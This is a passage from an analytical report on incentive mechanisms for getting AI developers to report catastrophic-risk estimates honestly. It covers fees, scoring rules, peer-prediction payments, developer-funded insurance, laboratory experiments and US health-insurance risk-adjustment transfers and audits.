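Suppose a developer's fee rises from zero to $1 billion as the share of "high" answers rises from zero to 100 percent. With 100 respondents, a developer saves $10 million by answering "low". In the example above, an honest answer after a high estimate earns 0.44 units more than a false one, so a unit has to be worth at least $23 million to offset that saving. If only three developers answer, a false answer saves $333 million. Honesty earns only 0.14 units more under the small-group version, so a unit has to be worth about $2.4 billion. Offsetting the saving with larger rewards is therefore much more practical if many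 outsiders also answer.

But real evidence comes in degrees, which makes the conflict harder to remove. A developer whose evidence barely justifies "high" gains almost nothing by choosing it over "low", so a small saving on the fee is enough to change its answer. Such evidence causes problems even without a fee. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, finds that in several well-known schemes that compare respondents' yes-or-no answers, most equilibria disappear when respondents know more than a yes or no can express.

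Asking for a probability doesn't solve the problem. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study forecasters who have a stake in the decision based on their forecasts. They prove that no finite budget can rule out manipulation. For any mechanism, there are beliefs for which the decision differs from the one that honest forecasts would produce by at least

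$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\times S,$$

where $\gamma$ limits the forecasters' combined outside stakes, $\beta$ is the budget for rewards and $S$ measures how strongly the decision responds to their beliefs. If the decision follows the average forecast, $S$ falls in proportion to the number of forecasters, so adding respondents helps as much as adding money.

A *quadratic score* shows why some manipulation always remains. It pays $\beta[1-(r-\omega)^2]$ for a forecast $r$, where $\omega$ is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it does not. A developer whose forecast differs from its true belief by $\delta$ loses $\beta\delta^2$ on average. Suppose the fee is the average forecast of 100 respondents times a loss of $100 billion. A developer then saves $10 million by lowering its forecast by one percentage point. The saving is proportional to $\delta$ and the average penalty to $\delta^2$, so a small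 enough understatement always saves the developer more than it loses. A developer that believes the risk is 1 percent reports zero if $\beta$ is $50 billion or less. Even if $\beta$ is $500 billion, it reports 0.9 percent.

These results apply to forecasts that the organiser can later compare with events. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no method for scoring answers against one another that deals with outside stakes, so the serum has no comparable guarantee. They do say that a large enough budget makes bribery unprofitable, because the briber has to outbid the rewards for honesty. This could protect outside experts from developers who try to buy their answers, but it doesn't help with developers' own stakes in the fee.

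Trout's second solution is to leave a developer's own answer out of the calculation of its fee, so that it can't lower the fee directly by lying. But its answer still affects its rivals' fees, and it may benefit if they pay more, which would give it a reason to exaggerate the risk instead of understating it. Suppose it gains 10 cents for every dollar that five rivals pay. With 100 respondents, one false "high" answer is worth $5 million to it, so a unit of reward has to be worth at least $25 million to keep a developer with a low estimate honest.

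Leaving out a developer's answer when setting its fee also discards what the developer knows about its own models. The other answers are a good substitute when all developers share the hazard, but not when the flaw is in one company's model and nobody else has seen it. In that case, the fee also won't fall when the company fixes the flaw. Like bets on rivals' reports, the Bayesian truth serum doesn't reward the company for disclosing such a flaw either.

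### What an outside funder can fix

A government can help even without a survey, provided the developers have private stakes. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that condition C, under which a group can divide any surplus or deficit without tempting anyone to lie, always holds if one participant has no private information. That participant can absorb the whole surplus or deficit because it has nothing to misreport. With the government in this role, the developers can use VCG payments, under which honesty is best whatever the others report, and the budget balances once it includes the government's account.

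With an outside funder, just two developers can also bet on each other's reports. If their estimates are correlated, the pair and the funder together satisfy even condition B. Suppose a hazard is 50 percent likely and each developer's estimate of it is right 80 percent of the time. Each pays the government a fixed 0.36 and stakes 1 on matching the other's report. An honest developer wins the bet 68 percent of the time and, after the fixed payment, breaks even on average, while a dishonest one wins 32 percent of the time and loses 0.72 on average. The government also breaks even on average, but two developers that agreed always to report "low" would together take 1.28 from it every time.

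Condition C can also hold without a funder if one participant's estimate is independent of everyone else's. This participant keeps any surplus in the payments and covers any shortfall, and another participant compensates it for the average effect of its own report. The theorem of d'Aspremont and colleagues requires only two participants whose estimates are independent of each other, but this isn't enough when a third participant's information links those estimates.

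For example, suppose two developers have independent estimates, each equally likely to be high or low, and an evaluator knows only whether the two estimates match. A lie by any one of the three makes the reports inconsistent, but the reports don't show who lied. If the group received a windfall for inconsistent reports, someone would gain by lying, no matter how the group divided the money.

Outside funding does not fix VCG when the developers share a loss, because a developer can still profit from a false alarm. The same problem arises if the government represents the public. The government could add the public's benefit from a delay to the developers' total if that benefit were known, but it depends on the hazard. A developer paid for sparing the public would be paid more for a more alarming report, whether or not the report was true. For a shared loss, the government would have to rely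 on bets, which again require a known prior and enough money.

### Evaluators who use the developers' data

When an evaluator works from a developer's own data, its results will be correlated with the developer's estimate, so they are not statistically independent of it. That correlation makes a bet on the evaluator's result useful. However, the developer must not control the evaluator.

In the earlier example, the evaluator's test came out "dangerous" 60 percent of the time for an alarmed leader and 40 percent of the time for an untroubled one. Suppose an untroubled leader could raise its own figure to 60 percent by choosing which data to hand over. It would then receive 0.575 on average for posing as alarmed, far more than the 1/4 needed to make the lie worthwhile.

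An evaluator with full access can instead check some reports directly. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares two ways of paying people when their answers are occasionally checked against trusted evidence. One bases pay only on the checks, and the other also compares people's answers with one another. The paper proves that, for a broad class of schemes, adding this comparison increases the number of checks needed, because the rewards must also be large enough to stop people from agreeing to give the same uninformative answer.

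For developers, this favours frequent inspection over elaborate payments. If hiding a warning is worth $405 million and an inspector checks the full test records 5 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed $8.1 billion to deter hiding it. Inspecting the records half of the time lowers that threshold to $810 million.

### Scoring forecasts against incidents

For incidents that happen from time to time, such as security breaches, the organiser can check the estimates against what happens, so it needs no prior and no comparison between answers. The quadratic score is one of many *strictly proper scoring rules*, which pay a forecaster most on average for reporting its true belief.

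In a *self-financed wager*, the forecasters fund the scores themselves. Each puts up a stake $m_i$, and its profit depends on how its score $s_i$ compares with the average score weighted by stakes:

$$m_i\left(s_i-\frac{\sum_j m_js_j}{\sum_j m_j}\right).$$

These profits always sum to zero, as *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) proves for a version that can also pass on money from a client. Suppose two developers each stake $10 million on whether there will be a serious breach this year. The first puts the chance at 1 percent and the second at 10 percent. Under the quadratic score, the second pays the first $49,500 if there is no breach, and the first pays the second $850,500 if there is one.

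Participants do best by reporting honestly, whatever the others forecast, because, as *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) explains, each participant's profit is a strictly proper score of its own forecast. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) attributes the scheme to Lambert and colleagues. They proved that it is the only family of wagers without randomness that balances the budget, keeps participants honest and meets three further conditions, one of which is that nobody can gain by splitting into several identities.

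Unlike VCG, the wager achieves both honesty and budget balance, because no decision depends on the forecasts and an outside event settles the wager. If a forecast of 10 percent led to a delay that prevented the breach, the developer that gave the warning would lose the wager because its warning worked. The organiser could cancel the wager whenever there is a delay, but then it would never score the most important warnings, those that led to a delay.

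Developers can also hide incidents, and one that predicted few for the year has a reason to do so. Wüthrich and colleagues cite work by Shi and others on forecasters who can affect the outcomes they predict. Discouraging harmful interference by $n$ forecasters may cost up to $n$ times as much as paying them for forecasts alone.

No such scheme can pay out after an existential catastrophe. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 1 percent. Compared with reporting zero, an honest forecast costs it 0.01 percent of $\beta$ if there is no disaster and earns it about 2 percent of $\beta$ if there is one. If money is worthless after the disaster, only the cost is left, so the developer reports zero. More generally, if money after the disaster is worth a fraction $w$ of its present value, a developer that believes the probability is $p$ does best under the quadratic score by reporting

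$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

At $w=1/2$, it reports a 1 percent risk as about 0.5 percent. A self-financed wager has the same flaw, because the developer that gave the warning would have nobody left to collect from.

Bets on smaller incidents would pay out, but they would not measure how often such incidents lead to catastrophe. The serum's main advantage for this kind of risk is that it does not require waiting for the catastrophe.

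### From a survey to an insurer

Trout has since put more weight on private insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout's December 2025 article, recommends a single specialised insurer to cover the major developers for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A mutual is another way for developers to pay one another according to risk. Each developer would still want to look safe to keep its premium low, but developers would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the losses.

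Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suggests that the government first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they don't, the government could require them to buy insurance and make insurers offer it through a joint company. US law shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law unless they organise a boycott, so a mutual might avoid some of the legal risk of direct payments between developers. Trout opposes letting each developer insure itself through its own subsidiary, because the subsidiary would be too dependent on its parent to restrain it.

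The case for insurers rests partly on their record with nuclear power. With very little data, they estimated that serious incidents would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. However, Trout's case studies show that insurers do badly with dangers they have not thought of, as they did with terrorism before 2001. Insurers would rely on audits, monitoring and attempts to make models misbehave, so they would depend less than a survey on what developers choose to say. Trout argues that even crude premiums based on a company's size and scale of deployment would discourage excessive risk.

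Trout is still interested in eliciting forecasts. A later call for research fellows, under the heading *Cristian Trout*, seeks a design for federal insurance against AI disasters costing more than about $10 billion. It describes forecasting losses well enough to set premiums as the critical challenge, and suggests adapting prediction markets or methods that compare respondents' answers.

Private insurance falls far short of covering such losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic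 losses, a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent verifiers, because insurers cannot see how their customers use and control AI.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also says that catastrophic cover may require a developers' mutual, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could push developers towards stricter safety standards. A bond's price reflects what investors believe about the risk, but they haven't seen the developers' unpublished test results.

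Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, would start by asking insurers to estimate the losses from an AI disaster. The US Treasury already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. Every year it describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate the losses, which exceeded $240 billion in a scenario about an attack on nuclear power plants. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version would estimate the size of a loss without asking developers to reveal anything. But a fee like Trout's also requires the probability of that loss, and much of the evidence about that probability is in the developers' own test results.

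## How people and firms have reported under such payments

AI developers have not tried any of these payment schemes, so the evidence on how people respond to them comes from laboratory experiments and American health insurance. Economists have tested several of the schemes, mostly on students playing for small sums. Health insurers have been paying one another since 2014 according to risks that they report themselves.

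### The AGV mechanism in the laboratory

*Flip a coin or vote?* (Hoffmann and Renes, 2021) tested the AGV mechanism on 150 people, mostly students at the University of Mannheim. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that could be worth a different amount to each member. The values were private and independent, as the AGV theorem requires, and each of the four possible values was equally likely.

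Each session had 18 rounds. In every round, members first chose between two of four decision rules: the AGV mechanism, a majority vote, a coin flip, and no project. A computer then applied the choice of one randomly picked member. In the first 12 rounds, members chose a rule before learning their own value, and in the last six they chose afterwards.

In the first 12 rounds, groups using the AGV mechanism made the efficient decision 189 times out of 223, or 85 percent. Groups using majority voting did so 77 percent of the time, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In theory, AGV should have reached 100 percent. The table gives the average gain per group in euros. For the last two columns, Hoffmann and Renes applied people's actual reports and votes to every possible combination of values.

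| Possible values (€) | AGV in theory | AGV in practice | Majority vote in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−3, −1, +1, +3** | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| **−3, −1, +1, +7** | 4.36 | 3.84 | 3.68 |
| **−7, −1, +1, +3** | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| **−3, −2, −1, +7** | 3.28 | 2.93 | 2.24 |

AGV lost between 11 and 32 percent of the gain it should have produced. It still beat voting when one member might care much more than the others, because votes don't record how much each member cares. Voting did better when values were evenly spread.

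The most damaging errors came from people who reported a value with the wrong sign, usually a positive value when their true one was negative. They did not profit from this, because an honest report was always at least as good for them as any other, given how the others actually behaved. Hoffmann and Renes suspected that some people had confused −3 with +3, so they added the version in the last row, where no two values have the same size. People still reported wrong signs, and the researchers found little evidence that they had misunderstood the experiment. Some participants seemed to favour carrying out the project.

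Hoffmann and Renes describe an experiment that Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac published in 2000. Members of groups of five or ten drew values between −10 and +10 and could report any amount in that range. Only about 10 percent of reports matched the true value exactly, and one very honest participant made many of those, but nearly all the reports had the right sign. Hoffmann and Renes count this as a test of AGV, but the paper's title refers to the "pivot process", which normally means Clarke's version of VCG. If the experiment used Clarke's version, people misreported their values even though honesty was their best strategy whatever the others did.

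### Who chose the mechanism

Before learning their own values, people overwhelmingly preferred AGV or a vote to a coin flip or no project. Most of those who then learned that their value was negative, including everyone with a value of −7 or −2, switched to no project when they could, as the theory of participation predicts.

But when the alternative was a coin flip, most people with negative values chose AGV or a vote. A developer that expects an unpredictable government order if the talks fail would likewise have more reason to join, even if its estimate is low.

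The choice between AGV and voting was close to even, and people's choices followed the rules' payoffs in the laboratory more closely than their payoffs in theory. Simpler payments may be more popular. In the *One Man, One Bid* experiment, participants bought votes at a cost that rose with the square of the number bought, and each received a rebate equal to the average of the others' payments, so the budget balanced. The payments moved money from those who gained from the outcome to those who lost. After trying both this rule and ordinary voting, 90 percent of groups of eleven chose to keep the payments.

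### Payments that use correlation

The Crémer–McLean auction has done worse in the laboratory. Nishimura and Hanaki, in *On the Performance of the Crémer–McLean Auction*, compared it with an ordinary second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Most participants in the ordinary auction learned to bid what the object was worth to them. When they added the lotteries that should let the seller capture the whole gain, participants overbid by more as the rounds went on, and fewer entered.

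One likely reason is that full extraction leaves an honest bidder with no profit on average, so a few mistakes by other bidders can make entering lose money on average. The fine on the lone dissenter has the same weakness, because an honest developer only breaks even on it.

Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards surprisingly common answers, has a better record. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names and terms they recognised on a list in which a third of the items were invented. Some participants earned money according to their serum scores, some earned a bonus for every item they claimed to recognise, and some had both incentives or neither. The table shows how often participants claimed to recognise an invented item.

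| Experiment | Neither incentive | Bonus only | Serum only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First (133 people)** | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| **Second (117 people)** | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

In the first experiment, Weaver and Prelec told the serum groups that honest answers would score higher, so participants may have responded to that promise more than to the scores. In the second experiment, participants therefore saw how much each answer had earned them right after they gave it. Among people with both incentives, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the survey. In a third experiment, 27 people saw their payments without any explanation of the method, and they too made fewer false claims as they went along.

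The experimenters deliberately set larger rewards for honesty than for lying. In the first experiment, someone with both incentives could gain about $4.17 by claiming to recognise everything, but would risk losing a one-in-three chance of winning $25. The result shows that people respond to a sufficient reward, but not that an affordable reward could outweigh a developer's interest in a lower fee or an earlier release.

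A more serious problem appeared in the group that received only the bonus. When Weaver and Prelec later calculated serum scores for this group's answers, claiming to recognise an invented item scored higher on average than denying it, because so many people had exaggerated that the false answer was surprisingly common. If most developers were already hiding their warnings, the serum might likewise reward them for continuing to hide them.

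The serum also could not correct honest mistakes. More than half of the serum group in the second experiment claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because it resembles "interjection".

People may also misreport when they see exactly how a scoring rule works. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a widely used rule under which honest reports of a probability are best. When participants had to report a known probability and the incentives were fully transparent, error rates exceeded 40 percent. Developers would study the payment formula, so a scheme could not rely on assurances that honesty pays.

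Experiments also support the worry about coordinated reports. *Truth by Consensus* (Camera, Garratt and Monnet, 2024) showed in theory and in the laboratory that a consensus process cannot guarantee true reports, even when everyone saw the event and some participants have to tell the truth. In *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025), one subgroup had a simple way to rig the outcome together, but there was little sign of collusion unless members could talk to one another, as frontier developers can.

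### Health insurers that pay one another

The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, stops insurers from charging sick people more than healthy ones. An insurer could therefore profit by attracting healthy customers and leaving the sick to its rivals. To prevent this, the law requires insurers whose customers have below-average risk to pay insurers whose customers have above-average risk. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, calculates the payments separately for each type of insurance in each state.

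The 557 insurers that took part in risk adjustment for 2025 owed a total of $11.17 billion and were due to receive $11.17 billion, according to CMS's *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026). Together, the two sums equal about 9 percent of premiums. In Alaska, only two insurers took part in the main market for individual policies, so one paid the other $21,927,175.11.

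Leaving out adjustments for local costs and for how much care people use, an insurer receives the following amount per customer each month:

$$T_i=P\left(\frac{R_i}{\bar R}-\frac{A_i}{\bar A}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the average premium in the state, less 14 percent for administrative costs. $R_i$ is the average risk score of the insurer's customers, which depends partly on their recorded diagnoses. $A_i$ measures what the insurer can already recover through premiums because its customers are older or its plans more generous. $\bar R$ and $\bar A$ are the state averages, weighted by number of customers. Each ratio therefore averages 1 across the state, so the payments sum to zero whatever the insurers report.

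Unlike the AGV formula, this formula does not make honesty the best choice. Suppose two insurers each have half the customers, $P$ is $600, and they differ only in their risk scores, 1.2 and 0.8. The second pays the first $120 per customer each month. If the first insurer raises its score by 5 percent by recording more diagnoses, it receives $134. If the second then does the same, the payment returns to $120. Both have spent money on extra record-keeping, but either would lose money by stopping alone. A very small insurer has a stronger incentive per customer, because its own score barely moves the average. With a score of 1.2 in a market that averages 1, it would gain $36 from the same 5 percent increase.

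Despite this incentive, the scores contain real information. In the main individual market in 2025, the quarter of insurers with the lowest claims costs paid an average of 13.2 percent of their premiums into the scheme, and the quarter with the highest costs received an average of 15.5 percent.

The amount of exaggeration is harder to measure. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of customers in that market with at least one condition that counts towards the score rose from 22.9 to 23.4 percent, while the share with three or more rose from 3.8 to 5.8 percent. This pattern would appear if insurers had searched harder for more diagnoses in customers already known to be ill, but also if sicker customers had joined. CMS lists coding practices among several possible causes of changes in risk scores and does not estimate how much each contributes.

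### What the audits correct

Auditors compare a sample of customers' recorded diagnoses with their medical records. If an insurer's error rate stands out, CMS multiplies its risk score by one minus that rate and recalculates the payments for the whole market. In the example, an insurer that had inflated its score from 1.2 to 1.26 would have an error rate of 4.8 percent. The correction would bring its score back to 1.2, and the insurer would return the extra $14 to its rival.

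CMS's *Summary Report of 2024 Benefit Year Risk Adjustment Data Validation (HHS-RADV) Adjustments* (2026) reports that the latest audits changed payments in 75 of 141 markets, down from 88 of 142 a year earlier. In Alabama's main individual market, for example, Blue Cross and Blue Shield has to pay back $18.3 million, with $13.8 million going to UnitedHealthcare and $4.5 million to Celtic. A genuine diagnosis may lack proper records, so an error does not prove that an insurer lied.

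Insurers return overpayments under the formula but pay no fine, so its deterrent effect depends on how reliably auditors find errors. The formula also corrects only insurers that stand out from the rest, so exaggeration common to all of them could go uncorrected. Corrections are also slow; CMS planned to collect the money for 2024 in autumn 2026.

### From insurers to AI developers

The insurance scheme shows that a government can make competitors pay one another billions of dollars under a published, budget-balanced formula. Participation is compulsory, and an insurer that fails to supply usable data faces a default charge, as four did for 2025. A developer that refused to report its test results could face a similar charge.

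The audits would be harder to copy for AI developers. An insurer gains by claiming too many diagnoses, and an auditor can look for the record behind each claim. Similarly, if a developer exaggerates a danger, an auditor can ask for the test that supports its warning. But a developer that hides a danger makes no claim to check. The auditor would have to search all of its records for something missing from the report, and would find nothing if the worrying result was never written down.

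Insurers also supply far more data than AI developers would. If an auditor checks 200 diagnoses and finds that 20 lack support, the true error rate is probably between about 6 and 14 percent. A developer may submit only one risk estimate for each new model. CMS based the weights in its 2025 risk scores on claims from 2019 to 2021, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. With only a few developers to compare, an auditor also could not easily tell which one was unusual.

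Even in health insurance, CMS supplements risk scores with a separate national pool for the largest losses. The pool reimburses insurers for 60 percent of a customer's costs above $1 million, and a small charge on premiums funds it. It paid out about $1.27 billion for 2025. The pool works because such cases are rare for one insurer but common across the country, and because it pays after the bills arrive. A developers' mutual could cover survivable AI accidents in the same way, but not a catastrophe that struck all its members at once.
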